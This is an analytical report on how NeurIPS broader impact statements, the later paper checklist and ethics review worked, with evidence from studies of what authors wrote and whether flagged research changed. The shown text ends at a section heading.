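# NeurIPS broader impact statements as a way to anticipate harms from AI research

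## What NeurIPS required in 2020 and what replaced it

A broader impact statement is a section of a research paper in which the authors discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its possible consequences for society. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference, required one in every paper in 2020. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate section with the paper checklist, a list of questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact that authors still have to answer in 2026. Both rules assume that researchers can foresee, by the time they publish, at least some of the harm their work may cause.

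### Peer review as a lever

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas scientists in many other fields use journals. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) outlines that year's review process. Authors submitted anonymous papers in early June. Each reviewer, a fellow researcher, read around four to six of them and scored each from 1 to 10. The authors had a week in August to reply. The reviewers then discussed each paper under an area chair, who oversaw a batch of submissions and made a first decision on each with a senior area chair. Four program chairs wrote the rules and made the final decisions in September.

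The organisers can reject a paper without review, for instance because it exceeds the page limit. This is called desk rejection, and it means that authors who want to publish must supply whatever the call for papers demands, even if they see no point in it. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, based his case for impact statements on this power. He told Quartz that publications directly affect researchers' careers, so changing what papers must contain could shift the direction of AI research.

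### The 2018 proposal

Hecht had made the case in 2018 with eleven co-authors from the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), the version they later posted as a paper, compared their field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of its treatments and ignored the side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that every paper and grant proposal consider all "reasonable" broader impacts, good and bad. Since papers already advertised the good ones, in practice researchers would have had to add the bad ones.

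Authors were to support each claimed impact with references to earlier research or reputable journalism, perhaps in a section near the end of the paper. As a first definition of "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. This threshold is workable and lenient, but it covers harms that journalists have already found and does little to identify new ones.

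When research seems likely to do more harm than good, the proposal first asks the researchers to describe mitigations, meaning technologies or policies that could prevent or reduce the harm. For example, the inventor of a new system for crowdwork (small online tasks, often very badly paid) might argue for extending minimum wage laws to such work, and should check that the system would still be useful at higher pay. If no such argument succeeds, reviewers of grant proposals should be very critical, because taxpayers have no duty to fund work that hurts them. Conferences should still publish the papers, but employers and tenure committees would later count a record of choosing harmful projects against the researcher.

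Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions when they motivate a paper by its benefits, and that many harms were foreseeable. For example, they wrote that it was obvious years in advance that autonomous vehicles could disrupt the job market. They also expected boilerplate statements, which they discouraged but considered better than saying nothing.

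### The 2020 rule

The NeurIPS program chairs took up the idea in early 2020. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to add a section on the potential broader impact of their work, "including its ethical aspects and future societal ...", and to cover both good and bad outcomes. The statement went on the additional pages with the references, so it did not count toward the eight-page limit for the main text.

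In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said they could write that a broader impact discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. Authors made this decision themselves. This report calls any statement that does this an opt-out, whatever its wording.

NeurIPS gave other authors little help with writing the statement. The FAQ offered three sentence openings to complete, on positive impact, negative consequences and what might follow if the system failed. It also linked to Hecht's proposal, a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one published paper as a model. The impact statement in that paper was 191 words long, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). The blog post gave the most help, but it was unofficial and authors did not have to read it. *Unpacking the Expressed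 Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes its guiding questions, several sample statements and a scheme for thinking through a technology's impact layer by layer.

The organisers also gave conflicting accounts of when the statement was due. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat (2020) that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to keep authors anonymous during review. But in its FAQ, NeurIPS asked for the section in the version that reviewers would read. According to figures from the program chairs that Nanayakkara and colleagues report, about 9% of submissions lacked the section, and most of the sections submitted were about 100 words long. The conference received more than 9,400 submissions that year, so about 850 papers lacked the section. Those that were accepted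 had to add it before publication.

It was also unclear whether a poor statement could get a paper rejected. According to the FAQ, reviewers would check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but the section alone could not lead to rejection. In the call for papers, however, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and gave as examples work that reinforces unfair bias or has harm as its primary purpose. Nanayakkara and colleagues saw a conflict between these two policies that invited confusion about the statement's purpose.

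The two passages are compatible on the most natural reading, which is that the chairs might reject research for being harmful, but not for having a poor broader impact statement. The review form fits this reading. Reviewers answered "yes", "no" or "only partially" to whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact. They answered a separate question about whether the submission raised ethical concerns, and NeurIPS told them to keep their score independent of that answer. A "yes" to the second question was called an ethics flag. If the area chair agreed with the flag, the paper could go on to ethics review, a separate assessment by people with expertise in ethics.

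The chairs forwarded only flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews, 13 in total. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that four were rejected and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic datasets. So, contrary to the FAQ, acceptance did depend on the wording of the statement for some papers. Nearly all other submissions were unaffected, since the 13 papers were about one in 700.

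### The 2021 checklist

The new program chairs for 2021 read the survey of the previous year's authors, followed a workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference, and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. The workshop's organisers had noted both praise and criticism of the rule in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020). The chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. They described their replacement for the rule in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021).

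The chairs put the questions in the paper template so that authors would see them while still writing. The answers appeared after the references and did not count towards the page limit. Most of the questions concerned disclosure, such as whether the authors had described the limitations of their work or supplied their code. The one on harm read: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" It left out positive impacts, which the 2020 rule had also covered. The chairs' examples of what authors might consider were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security.

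Every submission had to include a completed checklist, but authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a". Justification was optional, so an author could satisfy the new rule without any discussion. Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that "yes" was generally preferable, but that "no" was fine in some cases and was not a ground for rejection. They promised to instruct reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harms.

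In 2021, authors could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give societal impacts priority in the extra space, though they did not reserve it for that purpose. A paragraph on harm therefore took up space that could have gone to experiments or proofs, whereas in 2020 it had only taken time to write.

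### How ethics review worked

Ethics review continued alongside the checklist and expanded, now with public criteria. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that authors previously had no published account of which practices or outcomes would count as ethically relevant. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethics specialists and legal scholars drafted the guidelines. One part covered the effects of research on society, and the other covered conduct during the research, such as the handling of personal data.

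In 2021 the chairs also widened ethics review to every flagged paper, including those with little chance of acceptance on technical grounds, because they aimed to educate authors rather than police them. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, just under 3%. The chairs had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and aimed to assign two to each flagged paper. These reviewers joined the discussion and commented, and authors could respond, but only the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, which they did once. They made acceptance of eight other papers conditional on specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted.

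The process was weakest at the flagging stage, because reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. Of the flagged papers, 97% had a flag from only one reviewer. A cleaner test came from an experiment in which the chairs sent 882 submissions to two independent committees each. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the flags weren't purely random, but whether a paper got an ethics review clearly depended on who read it. The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. For about a quarter of the papers that two of them assessed, one saw an ethical issue and the other didn't.

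Late in the process, the chairs ran keyword searches and found submissions that nobody had flagged, including work on generating faces or voices and papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

The retrospective also contains a point in favour of the abandoned section. Replacing it gave authors the flexibility they had asked for, but made some of the ethics reviewers' work harder. Even with the pointers in the checklist, reviewers had trouble judging whether authors had thought about harm without reading the whole paper. Bengio and colleagues observed that designated sections on societal impact and limitations make this easier.

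### The rules since then

The 2023 question still covered only negative impacts. By 2024 it covered both positive and negative ones, and authors had to answer Yes, No or NA with a short justification. This restored part of what was required in 2020, though the justification need only be a line or two at the back of the paper.

The *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026) keeps the checklist mandatory but does not require a section titled "broader impacts". Authors should still consider negative impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the nine pages of main text. The organisers may reject papers that fail to meet the submission requirements without considering their merits, and the checklist guidelines warn that papers without the checklist "will be desk rejected". Answering "no" on the checklist, however, is typically not a ground for rejection, and the handbook repeats the 2021 advice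 that reviewers should reward candour.

Other rules in the same handbook have become stricter. On the 2020 form, ethics did not affect the score. In 2026, a paper can receive the top score only if it has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and having them is listed as a possible reason for the lowest score. Reviewers can flag major concerns under headings such as safety and security, deception and harassment, or human rights. Ethics reviewers still only advise, and the program chairs can still reject a paper in extreme cases.

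NeurIPS says some problems are clear enough to need no ethics review, and one of its two examples is "a paper that fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". (A dual-use method can serve harmful purposes as well as benign ones.) Reviewers should take such a paper to the area chair, and the possible outcomes are a request for revision or a rejection. An author with a dual-use method who answers "No" to the impact question can therefore find support in one passage of the handbook and grounds for revision or rejection in another, so the ambiguity of 2020 remains.

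Other conferences have different requirements. Since 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required a separate impact statement, which doesn't count toward the page limit, and it provides a stock sentence for authors who see nothing in their work that needs highlighting. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to follow a code of ethics, but its ethics statement is optional. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, require a limitations section and their own checklist, which includes a question on whether the authors discussed potential risks.

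## What the statements say

Because the 2020 rule was compulsory, every paper at that year's conference has a broader impact section under a heading that software can find. Two teams used this to study the statements. Ashurst and colleagues collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers and counted words, opt-outs and synonyms. Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300. Neither team had the statements from the roughly 7,500 rejected submissions, so their results describe only accepted papers.

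### Length and opt-outs

Most authors wrote one short paragraph. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

To find the opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, and read the other 361 by hand. They labelled 185 as opt-outs, which is 10% of all papers. The wording was ambiguous in 74 cases, for example where authors implied that a statement did not apply to them but then mentioned real-world applications. The team counted 45 of these as opt-outs. Counting all or none of them would have made the rate 11% or 7%, so the ambiguity makes little difference.

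The 60-word cut-off is a bigger problem because an author can write 80 words about a paper's contribution to its field, say nothing about society, and still count as having taken part. Nanayakkara and colleagues found such statements in their sample but did not count them. The share of papers with no discussion of societal impact was therefore probably higher than 10%.

Opt-outs were most common in theory (25%) and optimisation (24%), and rare in applications (2%) and in work on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). The rule let theorists opt out, so it is surprising that three quarters of the theory papers still had a statement. Statements were also shorter in theory, averaging 117 words compared with 203 in applications. But length was evidently a poor guide to how easily someone could use the work to do harm, since statements in computer vision, a field that includes face recognition,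 averaged only 166 words, while those in language processing averaged 223 even without the GPT-3 paper.

Papers written entirely at American institutions had longer statements (182 words on average) than those written entirely at Chinese ones (135). Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ, or that writing in English may be harder for some authors. Only three papers at the conference had an author at an African institution. Researchers in North America, Europe and Asia therefore thought of most of the harms in these statements.

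### Which impacts authors named

Nanayakkara and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method in which researchers read texts closely, label passages and group the labels into themes. Nanayakkara did the labelling, and all three researchers met regularly to discuss the groups. They stopped at 300 statements because new ones were adding little, then counted how many touched on each theme. With a random sample of this size, the larger percentages are accurate to within about five percentage points, not counting labelling errors.

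| Theme | Share of 300 statements | What authors had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Faster or cheaper computation |
| Bias | 24% | Discrimination, but also bias in the statistical sense |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Fewer errors, resistance to attacks |
| Privacy | 19% | Better protection of personal data, or more surveillance |
| Generalizability | 15% | Methods that work on more problems |
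| Accuracy | 13% | Better predictions |
| Environment | 10% | Energy saved or used |
| Labour | 6% | Jobs lost, productivity gained |
| Media | 6% | Misinformation, including fake images and video |

These figures include good impacts as well as bad ones, so they don't show what share of authors warned of each harm. Some authors in the environment row, for instance, claimed that their method would save energy. Efficiency and robustness, two of the three most common themes, are qualities that machine learning researchers would advertise anyway.

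Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all 1,898 statements. "Privacy" appears 403 times, "fairness" 243 times and "medical" 238 times. "Malicious" appears 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contain it, although authors could express the same idea in other words.

Privacy, bias and fake video were familiar topics in the press by 2020, so authors who named them met the minimum that Hecht and colleagues had proposed. The themes show little sign that authors identified new harms.

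### How authors described them

Nanayakkara and colleagues also used four main dimensions to describe how the statements differed in manner. One is valence, or whether a consequence is good or bad. The statement for one paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) listed benefits and added at the end that any such method might find military uses. Another is orientation, or whether the consequence concerns society, such as more surveillance, or the technology, such as a more robust system. A technical consequence can lead to a social one, since a more robust system in a self-driving car should mean fewer crashes, but authors did not always make the connection.

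The statements varied widely in specificity. One team worked through what its method could mean for parole decisions, while another named psychophysics and crowdsourcing as applications without explaining what would change in either. The last dimension, uncertainty, mostly concerned the methods themselves. One pair of authors, for example, warned that their theoretical guarantees depended on their assumptions being correct. That warning is useful, but a careful technical paper would include such a caveat anyway.

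Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to try to measure how positive the statements were. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". The team did not count how many statements were mainly positive.

This measure is crude, as they acknowledge. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but may not use any word on the list. Similarly, an author can warn about surveillance without using a synonym of "negative". "Positive" and "negative" are also technical terms in machine learning, as in "false positive". The counts are consistent with the close reading, in which some authors mentioned only benefits and others added a brief caveat about harm, but they can't establish how large the imbalance was. At least one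 of the negative words appeared in 80% of statements, so complete silence about harm may have been less common than the averages suggest.

Few authors made predictions that anyone could check. Only 10% of the statements gave a timeframe, usually just by distinguishing immediate effects from later ones. About 64% mentioned who might be affected, but often named only a field such as healthcare. About 21% gave advice on using the work, or AI in general, safely and effectively. Some authors told practitioners to check a model's assumptions, for example, and others called for better ways to detect fake video. About a quarter of the statements indicated who should act, and another 7% made recommendations without indicating whom they were for.

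Some authors argued that their work could do little harm because it only improved on existing methods. One team wrote that its work was unlikely to help people deliberately cause harm with technology that was "already available to anyone". This argument is reasonable for a single paper, but nearly every author in a field can make it, and many small improvements can add up to a capability that nobody had before.

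### The first year of the checklist

The 2021 texts were harder to study because there was no separate section to look for. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that searched papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and extracted the text up to the next heading. It found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of 2,334 papers (32.9%).

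The team checked for missed discussions by reading a dozen of the papers in which the program had found no discussion. They found none, but a dozen is a very small sample. If the program had missed a discussion in one of every five such papers, there would still be a 7% chance of finding none in twelve, and the true share of papers with a discussion would be about 46%.

Even 46% is only about half of the 90% of papers whose authors had not opted out in 2020. The 90% is inflated by purely technical statements, but probably not by enough to close the gap. It is therefore safe to conclude that far fewer authors discussed impacts once they no longer had to. The reason is less clear, because when the discussion became optional, it also started to count toward the page limit, and the question was narrowed to negative impacts.

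The lengths are harder to compare. The median discussion in the main text was 113 words in 2021, down from 138 for all statements in 2020. But the 2021 figure excludes discussions in appendices, where space was not limited, and 29% of the papers with a discussion had one there. Authors who included a discussion in 2021 were also self-selected.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 768 discussions. In 33 of them (14%), authors mentioned malicious users, who might do things such as create fake videos or conduct surveillance. At that rate, authors would have mentioned malicious users in about 110 papers across the whole conference, or 5% of those accepted. The same few harms came up repeatedly, although they differed greatly in severity, and some authors mentioned biochemical weapons.

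Mitigation was rarer. Authors proposed a mitigation in 26 discussions (11%) and carried one out in five (2.2%). In one of those five, they raised concerns about the energy needed to train large models and pointed to the faster algorithm their paper proposed. Authors described positive impacts in 84 discussions (36%), although the checklist had not asked about them, and nearly all of these discussions also covered negative impacts.

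One percentage in the study doesn't match its count. The team reports that 14% of the discussions traced possible harm to biased data or a biased earlier model, but counts 23 such discussions, which is 10% of 231. The other percentages for the discussions match their counts.

In 2020 about 31% of the sampled statements contained some recommendation, whereas in 2021 only about 13% contained a mitigation. The two teams counted different things, so the difference could come entirely from the labelling rather than from authors becoming less interested in preventing harm. The 2020 figure includes general advice to practitioners, such as checking a model's assumptions. The 2021 team had a separate category for limits, misuse and warnings about unsuitable applications, which accounted for 41 discussions (18%).

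Liu and colleagues interpret many of the 2021 statements as attempts to avoid responsibility. Authors left it to practitioners to be careful, attributed the problem to their whole subfield, or left the solution to future work. The team suggests that writing such statements might even strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control.

That is possible, but the statements can also be read more charitably. The team treats naming a malicious user as a sign that authors feel they lack control, but the checklist included malicious use as something to consider. And someone who proves a theorem about clustering may have no way to prevent its misuse. The criticism is more convincing when authors release a working tool, since they can decide what to release and to whom.

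### What ethics reviewers asked for

The same study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. The papers include every accepted paper that went through ethics review in 2021, plus any rejected ones whose authors agreed to make the reviews public. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers remain private, so the sample may leave out the most serious cases.

About a fifth of the reviews (21) concerned compliance with rules, such as missing details about the approval of experiments on people or animals. Sixty-seven covered broader issues, including discrimination, surveillance and datasets with ethical problems.

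Reviewers asked authors to add something in 64 reviews and to remove something in six. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem in 49 reviews and steps toward mitigating one in 26. Some requests went beyond wording. One reviewer objected to a dataset of small images that its creators had withdrawn. The authors said they had used it because an earlier paper had, and they agreed to replace it.

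Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were willing each time to adopt at least some of the suggestions. Their willingness deserves limited weight, because adding a paragraph takes little work and the decision on the paper was still pending.

Reviewers sometimes made the same excuse as authors. In 14 reviews, they described a problem as belonging to the wider field. One wrote that an image generator's potential for misuse was not unique to that type of model and should not prevent acceptance. Others told authors that a shared problem still needed discussing. A conference that judges papers one at a time has no obvious way to settle this disagreement, because each paper may add little to a risk that the whole field creates.

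### Evidence from later years

More recent evidence comes mainly from related conferences. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of the 133 papers, 37 (28%) used the page, and 29 of those discussed ethical implications. Most of the other eight only reported that an ethics board had approved the study. The average length was 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020.

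The ISMIR page took no space from the paper, and most authors still left it out. The page limit was therefore probably not the main reason discussions became rarer at NeurIPS in 2021, although music researchers may behave differently from the NeurIPS community.

The team also examined New Interfaces for Musical Expression, a music conference that requires an ethics statement. Of 50 papers there that mentioned AI methods, 49 included one. The instructions list funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most statements kept closely to those topics. Requiring a statement evidently gets it written, but the instructions strongly influence what it covers.

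The music researchers did name harms specific to their field. Of the 29 substantive statements, 13 mentioned copyright infringement and eight mentioned musicians and other workers losing income or jobs. A separate set of 25 prominent papers on music generation included 20 with an author from industry, and only two of the 25 mentioned copyright. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging the problem. The finding fits the concern that authors avoid naming harms that threaten their employers, but the sample is small and the team chose some of the papers itself.

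The closest recent parallel to the NeurIPS checklist is the ACL conferences' checklist, which is partly based on it. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

"Dismissed" is probably too strong. Only 223 of the 1,809 main-track checklists seem to have "no" as the answer to the question about risks, so most of the 53% must have chosen "not applicable". Some authors answered "yes" but pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. Some also filled in the form carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao found contradictory answers in 281 main-track checklists, or 15.5%, although their abstract puts the figure at 6%.

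Two preprints from 2026 show how much answers to the current NeurIPS question can vary. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* says that its authors do not believe the work has direct societal impacts. *CAPER*, which concerns software that turns ordinary questions into database queries, lists easier access to data as a benefit, and incorrect queries, over-reliance and misuse on sensitive databases as risks. Both answers are one sentence long. Two examples can't show which kind of answer is more common.

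### What the texts leave open

Authors can improve their checklist answers without improving their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that checked authors' answers on 234 volunteered papers at NeurIPS 2024. Authors who came back for a second check nearly always changed their answers, and often made their justifications much longer. But on 14 of the 15 questions, changing only the checklist text was enough to improve the scores the model gave. Length and detail, which several of these studies use as signs of effort, are therefore weak evidence that authors have thought about harm.

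A statement also does not show whether the harm it describes occurred. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the work for years and look for its effects, and most authors gave too little detail to make that possible. A warning that someone might misuse a method does not specify who, where or when, so no later event could prove it wrong.

The statements' effect on authors is just as hard to judge from the text. A researcher who thinks carefully about a theorem and finds no risk may write the same sentence as one who copies it from the instructions. Researchers who abandon a project because of its likely harms write no statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that most authors had written their statements near the end of their projects, when it was too late to change much. Even revisions made after criticism may affect only the wording. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026)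 found in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that authors had left the relevant methods and procedures unchanged in 83% of 446 papers that they resubmitted after an ethics flag at ICLR.

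## What authors did, and whether their research changed

A statement's text reveals little about how its authors worked, so several teams have surveyed or interviewed researchers, and one has compared papers that reviewers criticised on ethical grounds with later versions of the same work.

### Time and effort in 2020

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers the year NeurIPS introduced the requirement. Both worked at Element AI, a Canadian company, and they circulated the survey through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people responded, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

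Most of the 37 respondents spent less than two hours on their statement, and 31 (84%) wrote it only with their co-authors. More than 75% believed the statements were not considered at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of statements. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," but some others valued being made to reflect.

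The 37 were volunteers. If they had been a random sample, the true share of authors who worked without outside help would probably lie between 69% and 92%, but they seem to have been unusually successful at getting papers accepted. Most of those who spent less than an hour on the statement had work accepted, whereas NeurIPS accepted about one submission in five. Authors who submit several papers are more likely to have at least one accepted, which may explain part of the difference. The survey shows that some authors treated the statement as a formality, and many probably wrote it quickly, but the sample is too small to estimate how many or to compare students with professors.

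An author can easily write 169 words, the average statement length that year, in two hours, so working quickly isn't a sign of bad faith. But two hours leaves no time to consult the people a technology might affect, or to redo an experiment. The respondents were also mostly right that the statement hardly affected whether a paper was accepted, since only 13 papers went to ethics review. This fits Prunkl and colleagues' warning about weak incentives.

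### When researchers think about harm

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American institutions about the unintended consequences of their research. Ten were doctoral students or postdocs and ten were professors. Nine of the 20 worked mainly in AI or related areas.

All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, and 18 had seen them result from their own work. But they considered them only when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none. One said that a required statement may make researchers think about society while writing rather than while designing the study.

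Five participants relied on their institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. But under American rules, these boards don't review wider effects on society. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would bother to misuse an obscure research model. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and had come to terms with this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

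Bad experiences led researchers to change their work more than filling out forms did. Thirteen participants described decisions they later made because of consequences they had run into. Some adjusted a project or brought in an expert, and three ended a project or gave up an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. Supporters of impact statements wanted these kinds of changes, but most came after other people had seen or used the research.

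There was at least one exception. A participant recalled that, at the start of their doctorate, an adviser had turned down an idea because it could have negative uses. The idea was dropped before any work began, so there was no paper, and a study of published papers could not detect the decision.

Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is. The interviewees' admission that they had little foresight is fairly credible, though, because people tend to present themselves well when asked about ethics, which would lead them to exaggerate their foresight.

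### What compulsory forms produce

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025 and gave authors an extra page for it. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers in security and privacy, including former conference chairs. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference, and now used that thinking as a baseline for later papers. But two junior researchers had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section.

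The team found that the share of papers containing ethics vocabulary at four leading security conferences rose from almost nothing in the late 2000s to 22.3% in 2024. They left out 2025 because USENIX Security had made discussing ethics mandatory by then. The earlier rise shows that authors can start writing about ethics without a compulsory section, though the conferences introduced ethics policies and committees during that period. The team did not measure whether the rule changed anyone's research.

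Jinnath and Zhao analysed 73,922 checklist answers from EMNLP 2025. They give the number of papers as 3,124 in one place and 3,214 elsewhere. The larger number is correct, since it is the sum of 1,809 main-track papers and 1,405 in Findings (the conference's second tier), and 23 answers for each paper make 73,922. Their figure of 53% for authors who "dismissed" risks comes from only one of those 23 questions.

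They also judged 44.9% of the justifications for "no" answers in the main track to be poor, meaning that they were ten words or fewer. One of the study's own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", would count as poor because it has only eight words. The figure also covers every question that allowed a justification, and most of those have nothing to do with harm. Blank justifications are better evidence of carelessness. Of the 2,074 "no" answers, 213 had blank justifications. The question about risks had the highest blank rate, at 17.1%, or about 38 papers.

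The contradictions show that many authors filled in the form in a hurry. They don't show indifference to harm, since none occurred in the part of the form that covers limitations and risks. A contradiction occurs when an author answers "no" to a general question, such as whether the work used or created any data, code or models, and then "yes" to a follow-up about documenting them. The rate was 15.5% in the main track and 18.1% in Findings, so the 6% in the abstract can't be an average of the two.

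Authors sometimes say that a checklist will lead them to revise their paper as well as their checklist answers. Goldberg and colleagues surveyed users of their checklist tool at NeurIPS 2024. Of the 78 who replied, more than 70% planned to revise their paper or their checklist, and 35 described specific changes. But these users had volunteered to try the tool, few of the checklist's 15 questions concern harm to society, and plans to revise are weaker evidence of change than actual revisions.

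### Following flagged papers to their next version

Nishi and colleagues looked at revised papers to learn whether an ethics flag still has an effect after the paper has left the conference. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree.

The team collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and searched 185,194 reviews for ticked ethics boxes. The data for 2021 contained no public flags. From 2022 to 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

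The later versions were hard to find because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors. The team searched OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 results by similarity and publication year and kept the 601 best matches. They then read each match alongside the earlier version and confirmed that 446 were the same project.

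For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They then sorted the papers into five categories. "Methods" meant data, models, evaluations and experimental design, and "procedures" meant things like consent, oversight, and data access or release.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
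| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 papers (17%), the authors changed something about the research itself. Some removed information that identified people or restricted access to their data. Others obtained consent or ethics board approval, or added a safety evaluation. The second row of the table covers authors who rewrote their limitations, claims or discussion of harm. Such changes can make a paper more honest and may help readers use it safely, but they don't change the research.

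### How far to trust the 17%

The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Authors often improve their methods after a rejection and before resubmitting, so some of the 76 might have added the same safety evaluation without a flag. Testing this would require counting how often authors made the same kinds of changes to unflagged papers on similar topics. Reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that there should be many pairs of similar papers where only one was flagged.

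The team also did not check whether the flags were justified. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (2024), Alikhani and Prabhakaran complained that reviewers for language technology conferences mostly left the justification field empty or wrote something like "None". Other reviewers flagged papers just because a section was missing. If ICLR reviewers did the same, some authors had nothing to act on.

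The 2021 NeurIPS figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of the flagged papers that two of them assessed. In 58% of those cases, or about 35% of the papers, both reviewers saw none. If the same share of the 446 ICLR papers had no real problem, and all 76 changes were made to the remaining papers, then authors changed the research in about 26% of the cases that called for it, compared with 17% of all 446.

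A paper could also be flagged without going through a full ethics review. *Ethics Review Process for ICLR 2023* reports that the program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and decided which to send to an ethics committee. Nishi and colleagues searched for flagged papers, so their sample probably includes some authors who received one critical remark and others who received a detailed assessment.

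The matching could also have made authors look less responsive than they were. OpenAlex lists preprints, which many authors post around the time they submit a paper, before any reviews arrive. Such a preprint would show no response to a flag. The team describes no check on dates beyond using the publication year to rank candidates. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. The line between "no observable change" and "mainly wording" may therefore be uncertain. The 17% depends more on the distinction between changes to wording and changes to research, which is easier to draw.

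The largest gap in the evidence is the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers for which the team confirmed no later version. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. That would be the strongest effect a flag could have, and the study would miss it. But many rejected papers never appear anywhere, and the search will have missed some that did. Also, 1,100 of the 2,498 flags came from the 2026 conference, whose authors had only had months to publish a new version. It would be wrong to assume that most of the missing projects ended for ethical reasons, or that none did.

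Even with a comparison group, a study of flagged papers would test ethics flags, not impact statements. A reviewer who flags a paper makes a specific criticism after the work is done, whereas every author at NeurIPS in 2020 had to write a statement before submitting. If specific criticism rarely changes the research, a general request for a paragraph seems unlikely to change it more often. But authors who expect to write a statement could, in principle, make a safer choice early in a project, and the study would not detect that.

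### Concessions that did not last

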